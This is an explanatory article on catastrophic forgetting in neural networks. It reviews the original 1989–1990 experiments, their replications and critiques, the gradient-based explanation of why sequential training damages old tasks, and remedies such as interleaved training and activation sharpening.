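# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks: the original finding, its measurement, and interleaved training as the remedy

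## What is catastrophic forgetting?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, fast loss of a neural network's performance on earlier material when it trains on later material. In the usual first example, a small network trains on sums in which one of the numbers is a 1 (1 + 1, 1 + 2, 7 + 1 and so on) until it answers all of them correctly. It then trains only on sums that involve a 2. It learns these without trouble, but within a few passes through them it gets most of the old sums wrong, although none of the new sums contradicts the old ones.

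The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported catastrophic forgetting in 1989 under the name "catastrophic interference", the term most of the older papers use. Roger Ratcliff described the same kind of loss in models of recognition memory a year later. All three were interested in networks as models of human learning. Today the interest comes mostly from engineers who want to add abilities to a large model without repeating all of its training. The standard remedy, mixing old examples in with the new ones, has hardly changed since the early papers.

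### How a network learns

A neural network is a function that computes a list of output numbers from a list of input numbers, using many adjustable numbers called weights. If $x$ is the input and $w$ is the full set of weights, the output is $f(x; w)$. Training means changing $w$ until the outputs are correct.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the arithmetic network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each unit holds one number. The input units hold a coded version of a sum such as 1 + 3, and the output units should hold the code for 04. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a separate weight, adds the results, squeezes the total into a fixed range and passes it to every output unit through another set of weights. These units are called "hidden" because neither the question nor the answer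 specifies what they hold. The network has 28 × 50 plus 50 × 24, or 2,600 weights, and all of the sums share them.

Training starts from random weights and needs a measure of error, the loss. Hetherington and Seidenberg took the difference between each output unit's value and its correct value, squared it, and added up the squares. A loss of zero means a perfect answer. Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all neural networks, then works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

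$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ (the gradient) is the list of those slopes, one per weight, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Take a toy network with a single weight, whose output is $w$ times $x$. If $w$ is 2, $x$ is 1 and the right answer is 3, the squared error is 1 and the gradient is −2. With a learning rate of 0.25, one step moves $w$ to 2.5 and the error drops to 0.25. A second step moves $w$ to 2.75. (The arithmetic experiments used a rate of 0.25 too, though a handbook rule of the time, one divided by the number of input units, would have suggested about 0.036.)

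The loss in that formula covers only the examples in the current step, which in modern practice means a small batch. Everything the network learned earlier affects the step only through the current weights, which the step then changes.

An epoch is one pass through the whole set of training examples. The ones set in Hetherington and Seidenberg's version had 16 sums, so 40 epochs meant 640 presentations, with the sums in a new random order each epoch.

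Training data are the examples that change a network's weights. Test data only measure its performance, with the weights held fixed. In most machine learning, the network has never trained on the test examples, so a good score reflects a general skill rather than memorised answers. The arithmetic studies tested the network on the same sums it had trained on. It was important there that testing the ones midway through training on the twos gave the network no further training on the ones.

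### Sequential and interleaved training

In this literature, a task is a set of inputs and correct outputs that researchers train and test a network on as a unit. The ones sums are one task and the twos sums another. Later work often splits MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each. A new task may also be the same problem with different inputs, as when a model that predicts machine failures has to cover a new type of machine.

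Sequential training completes one task before it starts the next and never returns to the earlier data. Interleaved training draws on all the tasks throughout, in mixed order; early papers call it "concurrent" training. For two tasks, A and B, the schedules look like this:

| Schedule | Order of the training examples |
|---|---|
| Sequential | A A A A B B B B |
| Interleaved | A B B A B A A B |

Each row holds four A's and four B's. The same network can be trained on both schedules, with the same starting weights and number of steps, so that only the order differs. On the first schedule it typically ends up good at B and poor at A. On the second it ends up good at both. If interleaved training finds a single set of weights that handles both tasks, the network was large enough for both, so its size does not explain why the sequential run failed, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024)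 point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*.

The second schedule does require that A's examples are still available when B's arrive, which is often the whole difficulty.

Real data seldom come in blocks as cleanly separated as those in the first row. Van de Ven and colleagues also describe "task-free" settings, in which the probability of seeing each digit changes gradually and no switch is marked. The two rows are better read as the ends of a scale. Researchers favour the sequential end because it is easy to control.

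### Ordinary interference and the catastrophic kind

New learning disturbs old learning in people as well, an effect psychologists call retroactive interference. For example, someone who learns Italian after French may find Italian words turning up in their French. Networks with shared weights can hardly avoid some interference. Hetherington and Seidenberg give the example of a model that learns to read English words aloud. Once it pronounces GAVE correctly, practice on HAVE may shift weights that GAVE also depends on, causing ordinary interference that makes its pronunciation of GAVE worse.

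In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested that forgetting might be fairly mild, because the many small weight changes made to learn a new task could mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen instead found that networks forgot much more than people do, so they called the forgetting "catastrophic". The term has no numerical cut-off. Van de Ven and colleagues define it as a tendency to forget "rapidly and drastically", and in practice researchers use it when a network's performance on material it had mastered collapses after a little new training.

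The contrast between people and networks is less sharp than it once seemed. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave about 300 people and a matching set of small networks the same two tasks in succession. In task A, participants learned where six plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. A hidden rule placed each plant's winter location at a fixed angle from its summer location, such as 120° clockwise. Task B used six new plants. The rule stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30° for another, and shifted by 180° for a third. All three groups were then retested on the original plants, with no feedback on their winter answers.

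After the 30° shift, 47.5% of the people who had learned task B applied its rule to the plants of task A, but few did after the 180° shift. Similarity between the tasks had the same effect on the networks, but a stronger one. They switched to the new rule after the 30° shift and returned to the old one, without any interference, after the 180° shift.

So people also overwrite what they have learned, under the same condition as these networks. But slightly more than half of the people in the 30° group went back to the first rule, while the networks in that condition did not. The learning was also brief, at 120 trials per task, so the result is only weak evidence about skills that people have practised for years. It is still evidence against the idea that interference happens only in machines, although the networks' loss was more complete.

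### Stability and plasticity

Stability means keeping old abilities, and plasticity means acquiring new ones. The two conflict because both depend on the same weights. With a learning rate of zero, a network forgets nothing, but it can't learn anything either. A lookup table avoids the conflict by storing each answer separately, but it can't answer a question that isn't already in the table. A network can handle new questions because its examples share weights, but this sharing also means that training on new examples can change its old answers.

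Methods that reduce forgetting often make new learning slower or worse, as van de Ven and colleagues note. A low forgetting score alone is therefore weak evidence that a method is good, since a network that never changed would get the best score. Giving up stability does not guarantee plasticity either, because networks that train on a long series of tasks can gradually lose the ability to learn new ones.

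Holton and colleagues found a related trade-off in their human participants, in which reusing earlier learning sped up the next task but put the earlier one at risk. Participants who carried the second rule back to the first task had lost less accuracy when the new plants appeared in task B (a drop of 0.06, against 0.21 for those who kept the rules apart). They were also better at working out the winter position of a plant for which they had never received winter feedback (0.81 against 0.69). But they were worse at remembering where individual plants grew in summer, which they could not work out from a rule.

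### Why it matters in practice

A large language model starts to go out of date when its initial training, called pretraining, ends. Its developer can train a new model on the old and new data together, or continue training the existing model on the new data alone. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update deployed models centrally on a cycle of weeks to months, not after each conversation. At that pace, training a new model every time is hard to afford.

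Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates of the most expensive training run to date, which stood at hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI, the research group whose estimates Poleg uses, gives a steeper trend in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026), with training costs rising 3.5 times a year. The estimates are rough and cover only some models, but both suggest that a full rerun is very expensive for a routine update. Continued training is far cheaper, but it can erase knowledge gained in the first run, a problem that *When to Review* (2026) aims to solve. Even so, van de Ven and colleagues wrote in 2024 that practitioners tended to retrain periodically from scratch on all their data, because even continued training on old and new data together often gave unsatisfactory results.

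Companies that adapt someone else's model face the same problem on a smaller scale. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Thomson Reuters began with fairly simple fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on a narrow set of examples. The models got better at the target tasks, but their other capabilities deteriorated. This was one of the reasons the company moved to a longer and more elaborate training process. Lorica gives no figures for the deterioration.

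High-volume production generates so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict when machines at the engineering company Bosch will need maintenance. Over five years, the models had to cover 25 product configurations, and the earlier ones stayed in operation as new ones arrived. Continual learning methods, which are designed to learn from new data without losing earlier abilities, reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to alternatives that included plain fine-tuning.

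Updating a model doesn't always cause catastrophic forgetting. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six language models on web pages collected after each model's original cutoff date. Five of the six improved on questions about events before the cutoff, and average scores on thirteen general tests changed by no more than 0.01. Öncel and colleagues think the main reason is the data. Only about 30 to 40% of the web addresses in the new collections had never appeared in an earlier one. The rest were pages that had been collected before, some of them unchanged. The new data therefore included much of the old, so this kind of update falls somewhere between A A A A B B B B and the interleaved schedule.

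## What did the experiments of 1989 and 1990 find?

The experiments that gave catastrophic forgetting its name were near the sequential end of that scale. In McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic experiment, only two of the 17 twos sums were also ones sums. Their 1989 chapter, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, also described a second experiment, on lists of paired words, and they could compare its results directly with people's. Ratcliff worked independently, with a different kind of network.

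All of these networks learned by backpropagation, which computes the gradient by working back through the layers from the errors at the output units to find how much each weight contributed. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the method in 1986. By the end of the decade psychologists were using it to build "connectionist" models of the mind, in which reading a word or recalling a fact consists of activity passing through a network of simple units. McCloskey and Cohen wanted to know whether such a network could learn things one after another, as people do.

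### The arithmetic network

The arithmetic network had 28 input units and 24 output units. It represented each digit by turning on three neighbouring units in a row of 12. The first three units stood for 0, the second to fourth for 1, and so on up to 9. Two input rows held the two numbers in the problem, and the other four input units marked the operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division). The output had one row for the tens digit and one for the last digit. The training targets were 0.9 for units that should be on and 0.1 for units that should be off.

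This code gives nearby numbers similar patterns. Digits that differ by one share two of their three units, digits that differ by two share one, and digits further apart share none. As a result, the input patterns for 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 differ in only two of 28 units, although the network has to produce different answers for them. Hetherington and Seidenberg compare the code to the "thermometer" codes that other modellers had used for continuous quantities.

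McCloskey and Cohen first showed that a network of this kind could learn arithmetic. When they drew the training problems at random from the whole set, it learned to add and multiply every pair of digits from 1 to 9.

McCloskey and Cohen then trained the network on the two sets of sums in sequence, because this seemed closer to school, where children meet easy problems before harder ones. They trained it on the 17 ones sums (1 + 1 to 1 + 9 and 2 + 1 to 9 + 1) until every output unit came within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set. They then trained it on the 17 twos sums, testing it on both sets after each pass.

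A network's output almost never equals a target pattern exactly, so they needed a rule for scoring answers as right or wrong. They added up the squared differences between the output and the pattern for each possible answer, and took the answer with the smallest total as the network's answer. They called this the "best match" criterion. Suppose the network's output for 1 + 3 is perfect except at two units in the row for the last digit. The fifth unit should be on (0.9) for a 4 and off (0.1) for a 5, and the eighth should be the reverse. If the fifth is at 0.6 and the eighth at 0.4, the squared differences add up to 0.18 for a 4 and 0.50 for a 5, so the answer counts as 4 and is scored correct, even though both units are far from their targets. If they drift to 0.4 and 0.5, the totals become 0.41 for a 4 and 0.25 for a 5, and the answer is scored wrong.

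The best-match rule is therefore lenient. Even a quite distorted output counts as correct unless it looks more like some wrong number than like the right one.

### How fast the ones sums disappeared

Hetherington and Seidenberg report that the score of McCloskey and Cohen's network on the 17 ones sums fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after a second. That is roughly ten correct answers and then five. The network had trained on each ones sum about 35 times, but saw each twos sum only once per pass. During the first passes it also got much worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, even though these sums belonged to both sets and it was still training on them.

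Another common account of the same experiment gives different figures, with the score falling to 20% within the first five passes and to 1% in the next five, and the network answering none of the ones sums correctly by the fifteenth pass.

The two accounts probably describe the same curve. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) reprints the graph of McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment, and its horizontal axis groups the passes in fives (1–5, 6–10 and so on). If McCloskey and Cohen grouped the arithmetic results the same way, then 20% is the average over the first five passes, not the score after the fifth. The first two passes, at 57% and 30%, contribute about 17 points to that average, so the other three would have averaged about 4%, which is a plausible step on the way down to 1%.

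McCloskey and Cohen averaged their results over only two runs. Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network and ran it five times with the original settings, starting from new random weights each time. They also removed 2 + 1 from the ones set and 1 + 2 from the twos set, leaving 16 sums in each and no overlap.

The network learned the ones sums easily. It answered all 16 correctly by the best-match rule after 15 epochs, and its average error was 0.038 after 40. One epoch of training on the twos raised the average error on the ones to 0.734, and five epochs raised it to 1.41. For comparison, a fully confident answer that was wrong by one in the last digit would have an error of 1.28, since two output units would each be off by 0.8. The average number of ones sums answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one epoch on the twos and to 2.8 after five.

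In the replication, accuracy on the ones sums first fell to 54%, very close to the original 57%. Forgetting was severe in both experiments, but the later decline was less complete in the replication. After 40 epochs on the twos, the rebuilt network still answered about one in eight of the ones sums correctly, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's network had reached zero by the fifteenth epoch.

### Two answers to the same cue

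The arithmetic experiment had no human control group. McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment copied a 1959 study by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood that had human results.

Barnes and Underwood's participants learned a list of eight pairs, each made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal". They practised until they could supply every adjective. Then they learned a second list with the same syllables and new adjectives, so that "dax" now went with "keen". Psychologists call this the AB–AC design, where A is the cue and B and C are the two answers. Barnes and Underwood asked for the original adjectives at various points, from 1 to 20 trials into the second list. Recall of the first list declined gradually, and people who had nearly mastered the second list could still produce slightly more than half of the first. The comparison groups, as McLaren (1993) describes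 them in *APECS*, suggested that time alone did not explain the decline.

If the input were only "dax", the network would have two correct outputs for one input, and no set of weights could produce both. McCloskey and Cohen therefore used one group of input units for the syllable and another for the "list context", a fixed arbitrary pattern that marked which list the question was about. "Dax" plus the first context should give "regal", and "dax" plus the second should give "keen". With interleaved training on both lists, the network learned all the pairs without difficulty.

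McClelland and colleagues compared the timing of forgetting in people and in the network when the two lists were learned in sequence. People were still above 50% on the first list when their learning of the second had levelled off. The network lost practically all of the first list before it could give a single correct answer from the second, so for a while it could produce neither. This rules out the idea that the new answer simply outcompetes an old one that is still there.

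Later in training, the network began to give answers from the wrong list. When given "dax" with the first list's context, it produced "keen". McCloskey and Cohen saw this whether they represented each word with a single unit or with a pattern across several units.

McLaren found the same problem in a much smaller version of the task, with two pairs in each list and a slightly modified form of backpropagation. After 250 cycles through the first list and 250 through the second, the network failed the first list even when scored by the best-match rule. When McLaren alternated the two lists instead, the network learned both.

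The comparison with people is not quite fair. Barnes and Underwood's participants were adults who already knew the adjectives and had spent years learning arbitrary names for things, whereas the network started from random weights and was trained only on the two lists. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the learning method from the effect of having no prior learning. It does show that a standard network behaves very differently from a person when both learn the same two lists in the same order.

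### Changes that did not help

McCloskey and Cohen tried several ways to keep the network from forgetting the first list. One was to vary the number of hidden units, since a larger network might have room to store the two lists in different places, but this made little difference. Hetherington and Seidenberg found the same for arithmetic, where networks with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units gave similar results.

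McCloskey and Cohen also tried overtraining, which means continuing to train the network on the first list long after it had mastered it, as extra practice usually makes a memory more durable in people. They also changed the learning rate, changed the target values from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0 and 1, and froze some of the weights after the first list so that the second list could not alter them. None of these measures reduced the interference to a satisfactory level.

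McCloskey and Cohen concluded that more new learning causes more interference with old learning, and that the interference was catastrophic only when training was sequential.

Their failed remedies are evidence that the effect did not come from an unlucky choice of settings. They are weaker evidence about networks in general, because every variation stayed within one family of small networks with one hidden layer and used the same learning rule. In McLaren's paper, for example, a modified form of backpropagation gave each hidden unit its own adjustable learning rate, and a network trained with it kept the first list after learning the second.

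### Ratcliff's models of recognition memory

In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) examined the same question for a different kind of memory, recognition. In a recognition experiment, people study a list of items, usually words, and then decide whether each test item was on the list, without having to produce the items themselves.

Ratcliff's models were based on the "encoder", a network that passes its input through a layer of hidden units and tries to reproduce it as output. Training adjusts the weights until the copy is accurate. The network can then make recognition judgements without storing a list of items. A test item counts as familiar if the network reproduces it well and as new if it doesn't. Ratcliff presented the items one after another, as an experimenter would, and then tested how well the network had retained them.

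The first problem was that both small and large networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they were trained on new ones. A single training trial on a new item could do substantial damage. When a network was then given an old item to copy, it often produced a blend of that item and the one it had just learned.

Ratcliff's second problem concerned discrimination, the gap between a network's responses to studied items and to items it had never seen. More learning either narrowed this gap or made it fluctuate without steady improvement, although one would expect study to widen it. The arithmetic experiment has no counterpart to this problem.

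This happens because a network that trains on enough copying problems gets better at copying in general, and so also makes good copies of patterns it has never studied. Since accurate copying is its only sign of familiarity, new items start to look like studied ones. People, by contrast, get better with repeated exposure at both recognising studied items and rejecting new ones. McClelland and Chappell (1998) start from this finding in *Familiarity Breeds Differentiation* and reproduce it with a different kind of model, in which separate detectors for each item learn how likely each of its features is.

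The discrimination problem makes Ratcliff's case harder to answer than the forgetting result alone would. A remedy that only protected old weights would not solve this problem, because it occurs even when the network reproduces its studied items accurately.

Ratcliff also tried several modifications. Adding hidden units did not reduce the forgetting. In the larger networks, studying items in groups (A and B together, then C and D), which gives the items in each group a little interleaved training with each other, protected them better than studying them one by one, although the networks still forgot a great deal. To improve discrimination, Ratcliff added response units that were supposed to react differently to old and new items, but they became active for every input. Adding a context pattern, like the one that marked the lists in McCloskey and Cohen's network, did not improve discrimination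 either.

Tetewsky, Shultz and Buckingham (1993), in *Reducing retroactive interference in connectionist models of recognition memory*, started from the premise that backpropagation produces too much interference to model how people perform in this kind of recognition task. They then ran three sets of simulations on an expanded version of Ratcliff's first experiment to see how far that conclusion holds.

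### The objection about strict blocks

Hetherington and Seidenberg made the main early reply to the arithmetic experiment. They accepted the result but disputed its relevance. McCloskey and Cohen had argued that interleaved training is an unrealistic model of how children learn, because children do not meet all of arithmetic at once. Hetherington and Seidenberg replied that the sequential schedule is just as unrealistic, because besides putting the easy sums first, it groups the problems strictly by type, so the ones never come back once the twos begin.

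Schools teach arithmetic differently. Textbooks usually order addition problems by the size of the answer rather than by the number being added, and successive problem sets overlap a good deal. When children learn their multiplication tables, their practice sheets mix new problems with ones from earlier lessons, so a child who moves on to the twos keeps practising the ones.

Two further simulations supported the objection. In one, the network relearned the ones sums faster than it learned a comparable new set, so training on the twos had not completely erased them. In the other, a schedule that gradually replaced old sums with new sums avoided the collapse. Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that small changes to the procedure give very different results, and that it would be a mistake to read too much into the original experiment.

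Their point is a good one about arithmetic, but it does not apply to the other experiments. Barnes and Underwood's participants learned all of the first list before any of the second, and they still remembered about half of the first. The network had the same schedule, but its performance collapsed. Recognition experiments are also strictly sequential. Hetherington and Seidenberg acknowledged this about Ratcliff's work, which they praised, and accepted that his networks' failures suggest that backpropagation in multilayer networks is the wrong account of that kind of memory. They asked how much other learning resembles these experiments. In a typical recognition experiment, the items are simple and unrelated, such as lists of letters or words, and they go by too quickly for much rehearsal. Learning to add or to read has none of these features.

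Both sides agreed that a standard network forgets catastrophically when old material is never presented again, but they disagreed about how often human learning is like that. Hetherington and Seidenberg thought this question had to be answered by observation. They said no small demonstration could settle it, including their own simulations, because each one tested only one of a very large number of possible combinations of network, learning procedure and training schedule.

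The objection matters less to engineers, because continued training on new data alone is much like the schedule that Hetherington and Seidenberg considered artificial for children.

### Why psychologists cared

Connectionist models had attracted psychologists partly because of their shared weights, which make performance on any one item reflect everything the network has learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg give the example of a reading model by Seidenberg and James McClelland. It can account for how inconsistent spellings affect people's reading, because words such as GAVE and HAVE affect the same weights. Rumelhart and McClelland had explained how children learn the past tense of English verbs in a similar way.

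McCloskey and Cohen's results suggested that this same property made the models implausible as accounts of memory. Storing memories separately, as a lookup table does, would remove what had made the models interesting, and most people do not learn most things by training on everything at once.

The difficulty was most serious for memories of single events. A child may practise 1 + 3 hundreds of times, but a particular birthday party happens only once and can't be interleaved with other parties afterwards. Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, described catastrophic interference as a major criticism of models based on backpropagation, since it seems to leave a network unable to remember individual episodes.

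In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that perceptrons, an earlier and simpler kind of network, could not solve certain problems. Some readers wondered whether McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff had found an equally basic limit on the networks of the 1980s, though no one had proved that there was one. Hetherington and Seidenberg thought the subject needed a systematic analysis like Minsky and Papert's, and that neither their own simulations nor McCloskey and Cohen's came close to one.

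Before 1989, researchers knew that new learning in a network with shared weights disturbs old learning, but an effect this large had gone largely unremarked. McCloskey and Cohen complained that the literature sometimes presented this interference as "mild and/or readily avoided", and they suspected that this was why it had received so little attention. Hinton and colleagues, for example, had suggested in 1986 that the disturbances might mostly cancel out.

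Interleaved training also hid the effect, because most simulations of the period used it. These included Seidenberg and McClelland's reading model and NETtalk, a network by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg that learned to read English text aloud.

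## Why does training on a new task damage an old one?

Catastrophic forgetting does not show up in interleaved training because the old examples stay in the loss. Sequential training drops them, so the loss no longer penalizes weight changes that make the old answers wrong. How much the network forgets depends on the directions in which the two tasks push the weights, and on how steeply the old task's loss rises as the weights move away from the values that solved it.

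### One step on the new task

Call the old task A and the new task B, with losses $L_A$ and $L_B$ and gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$. A gradient descent step on B changes the weights by $-\eta g_B$. If the step is small, each weight contributes to the change in A's loss by roughly the slope of A's loss in that weight times the change in the weight. Adding up the contributions gives

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta \, g_A \cdot g_B$$

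The dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. If the gradients point in roughly the same direction, it is positive, and a step on B also improves A. If they point in roughly opposite directions, it is negative, and the step damages A. If they are at right angles, A's loss hardly changes. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, define the positive case as transfer and the negative case as interference. The definition is symmetric, so if a step on B damages A, a step on A from the same weights damages B.

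The formula covers one small step. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) extends the idea to a whole training run. It derives an upper limit on forgetting from the dot products accumulated over all steps, plus a term that depends on the squared learning rates.

Gradient agreement measured only at the start of training on the new task is a weaker guide to forgetting than a simple comparison of the answers the two tasks require. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, Ibrahim (2026) trained small simulated electrical circuits, whose adjustable conductances serve as weights, on a task A and then on many random versions of a task B. The agreement between the two tasks' gradients at the switch had a correlation of −0.691 with the forgetting that followed, while the comparison of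 required answers had a correlation of −0.935.

### Leaving the minimum

If training on A has finished, the weights are at a minimum of A's loss, where $g_A$ is zero. The formula therefore predicts no damage, whatever B is. The first step on B does little harm, but it moves the weights away from the minimum to a point where A's loss has a slope again.

Let $d$ be the total change in the weights since training on A ended. Let $H$, the Hessian, be the table of second derivatives of A's loss, which records how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. After a change of $d$, A's gradient is about $Hd$, and the damage accumulated on the way is about

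$$L_A(w_A + d) - L_A(w_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \, d^\top H d$$

where $w_A$ stands for the weights at the end of training on A. Doubling the distance in a given direction therefore quadruples the damage. The two formulas agree with each other. After one step on B, $d$ is $-\eta g_B$ and A's gradient is about $-\eta H g_B$. The dot product of that with $g_B$ cannot be positive near a minimum, so a second step in the same direction either raises A's loss or leaves it alone.

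Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used this approximation to derive an upper limit on forgetting of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\lVert d \rVert^2$, where $\lVert d \rVert$ is the distance the weights move and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Forgetting should be mild if the weights move little or if A's minimum is flat. They trained networks on Permuted MNIST, in which each task shuffles the pixels of the digits in a different fixed way. They compared "stable" settings that tend to lead to flat minima, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, with ordinary "plastic" settings. The forgetting score was 1.6 with stable settings for both tasks and 19.4 with plastic settings for both. It was 4.8 with stable settings for the first task alone and 12.5 with stable settings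 for the second alone. The larger benefit from stable settings on the first task fits the formula, since $\lambda_{\max}$ measures the old task's curvature.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, found the same relation in small language models. They pretrained a model with 60 million weights in two ways, one of which favours flat minima, and then fine-tuned both versions on computer code. When the two had learned the code equally well, the loss on the original kind of text had risen by about 0.1 in the version pretrained to favour flat minima and 0.5 in the other.

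Both results assume that A's loss is roughly a quadratic bowl and that training on A has reached the bottom. Mirzadeh and colleagues admit that the quadratic approximation can be arbitrarily bad for large changes in the weights. If training on A stops short of the bottom, A's loss still has a slope, so even the first step on task B can damage A. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured this effect on pairs of two-class image tasks. Twenty steps into B, the leftover slope accounted for 10 to 35% of the estimated damage in networks that averaged 97 to 99% accuracy on their tasks. In a small network that reached only 78%, the share was 23% in one version of the experiment and 57% in the other.

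### A network with two weights

The smallest example has two inputs, two weights and one output, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Task A has one training example, the input (1, 1) with a target of 2, and task B has one, the input (1, 0) with a target of 0. The loss is the squared error.

The gradient for an example is twice the error times the input, so training on one example moves the weights only along that example's input. From zero weights, training on A increases both weights equally until they reach (1, 1). Task B then starts with an output of 1 where it should be 0. Its input has a zero in the second place, so only the first weight changes. With a learning rate of 0.25 the weights go through these stages:

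| Stage | Weights | Output for A (target 2) | Output for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| One step on B | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Two steps on B | (0.25, 1) | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| After training on B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Training on B cuts A's output from 2 to 1. A's gradient is zero before the first step, so the rise in A's loss from 0 to 0.25 on that step comes entirely from curvature. By the second step, A's gradient is (−1, −1) and B's is (1, 0). Their dot product is −1, so the first formula gives a further rise of 0.25. The actual rise is 0.31, and curvature accounts for the difference. Over the whole of B's training, $d$ is (−1, 0) and every entry of $H$ is 2. Half of $d^\top H d$ is 1, which is exactly A's final loss because the loss in this example is quadratic.

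The weights (0, 2) give the right output for both tasks, so lack of capacity is not the cause. Interleaved training reaches them, but training on B alone can't, because B's gradient for the second weight is always zero.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, describe the geometry for any linear network of this kind. The weights that solve a task form a flat set, here a line, and training moves the weights to the nearest point on it. Each move brings them closer to any solution that the tasks share. In the example, the network forgets task A, but its distance to the shared solution (0, 2) shrinks from 2 to 1.41 after task A and to 1 after task B. Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting can be arbitrarily bad for some task orders and zero for others.

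Now suppose that B's input is (1, −1) instead, with a target of 2. Training moves the weights along (1, −1), from (1, 1) to (2, 0). A's output is still 2, because the increase in one weight cancels the decrease in the other. A's output would stay the same for any target, since the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) uses this idea in a training method for larger networks. In each layer, the method allows only weight changes at right angles to the activity that the old tasks produced there, so the old outputs don't change.

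### Overlapping hidden representations

In a larger network, the output weights multiply the activations of the hidden units rather than the raw inputs. Write $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the lists of hidden activations that an example of A and an example of B produce, and $e_B$ for the output error on B. If only the output weights move, one step on B changes the network's output for A by

$$-2\eta \, e_B \,(h_A \cdot h_B)$$

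The damage is thus the product of the error on the new example and the overlap between the two patterns of activity. If either is zero, the step does not change A's output.

Robert French called forgetting "a direct consequence of the overlap of distributed representations" in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991). He measured the overlap of two activation patterns by taking the smaller of each hidden unit's two activations and averaging over the units. The patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4, or 0.3.

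French then reduced the overlap with activation sharpening. For each training example, this method slightly raises the activations of the few most active hidden units and lowers the others. With French's factor of 0.2, a chosen unit at 0.6 rises to 0.68 and another at 0.3 falls to 0.24. The method then backpropagates the difference, so that the weights leading into the hidden layer change to produce the sharper pattern. Over many repetitions, each example comes to strongly activate only one or two units. Backpropagation barely changes the weights of a nearly inactive unit, so a new example then disturbs few of the weights that old examples depend on.

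French tested sharpening on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units, which learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. Without sharpening, relearning one of the old associations took 330 cycles on average over 20 runs. Sharpening one unit cut this to 81 cycles, and sharpening two cut it to 53, but with three units it rose to 175 and with four to 326. A single-unit code offers only eight distinct patterns for the twelve associations, while a two-unit code offers 28. French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives enough patterns for all the associations, which here is two. The test measured relearning speed, so it does not show that the network could still produce the old associations without retraining.

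French expected sharpening to worsen generalization, but had not yet measured the effect. A network handles a new input well when much of what it has learned bears on the answer, and sharpening concentrates that information in a few units. A later workshop report, French's *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (which shares its main title with McCloskey and Cohen's chapter), added that sharpening stopped working on large data sets because so few distinct patterns were available. At the same workshop, Stephan Lewandowsky disputed the claim that sharpening harms generalization. In his simulations, sharpening reduced interference without harming generalization, but methods that narrowed the range of inputs to which each hidden unit responds did harm it. The effect on generalization therefore seems to depend on how a method removes the overlap.

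### Why the output layer favours recent classes

A network that sorts images into classes usually has one output unit per class. Each unit produces a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The slope of this loss with respect to a class's score is $p - 1$ for the correct class and $p$ for any other, where $p$ is the current probability of that class. Each training step therefore pushes the correct class's score up and all the others down.

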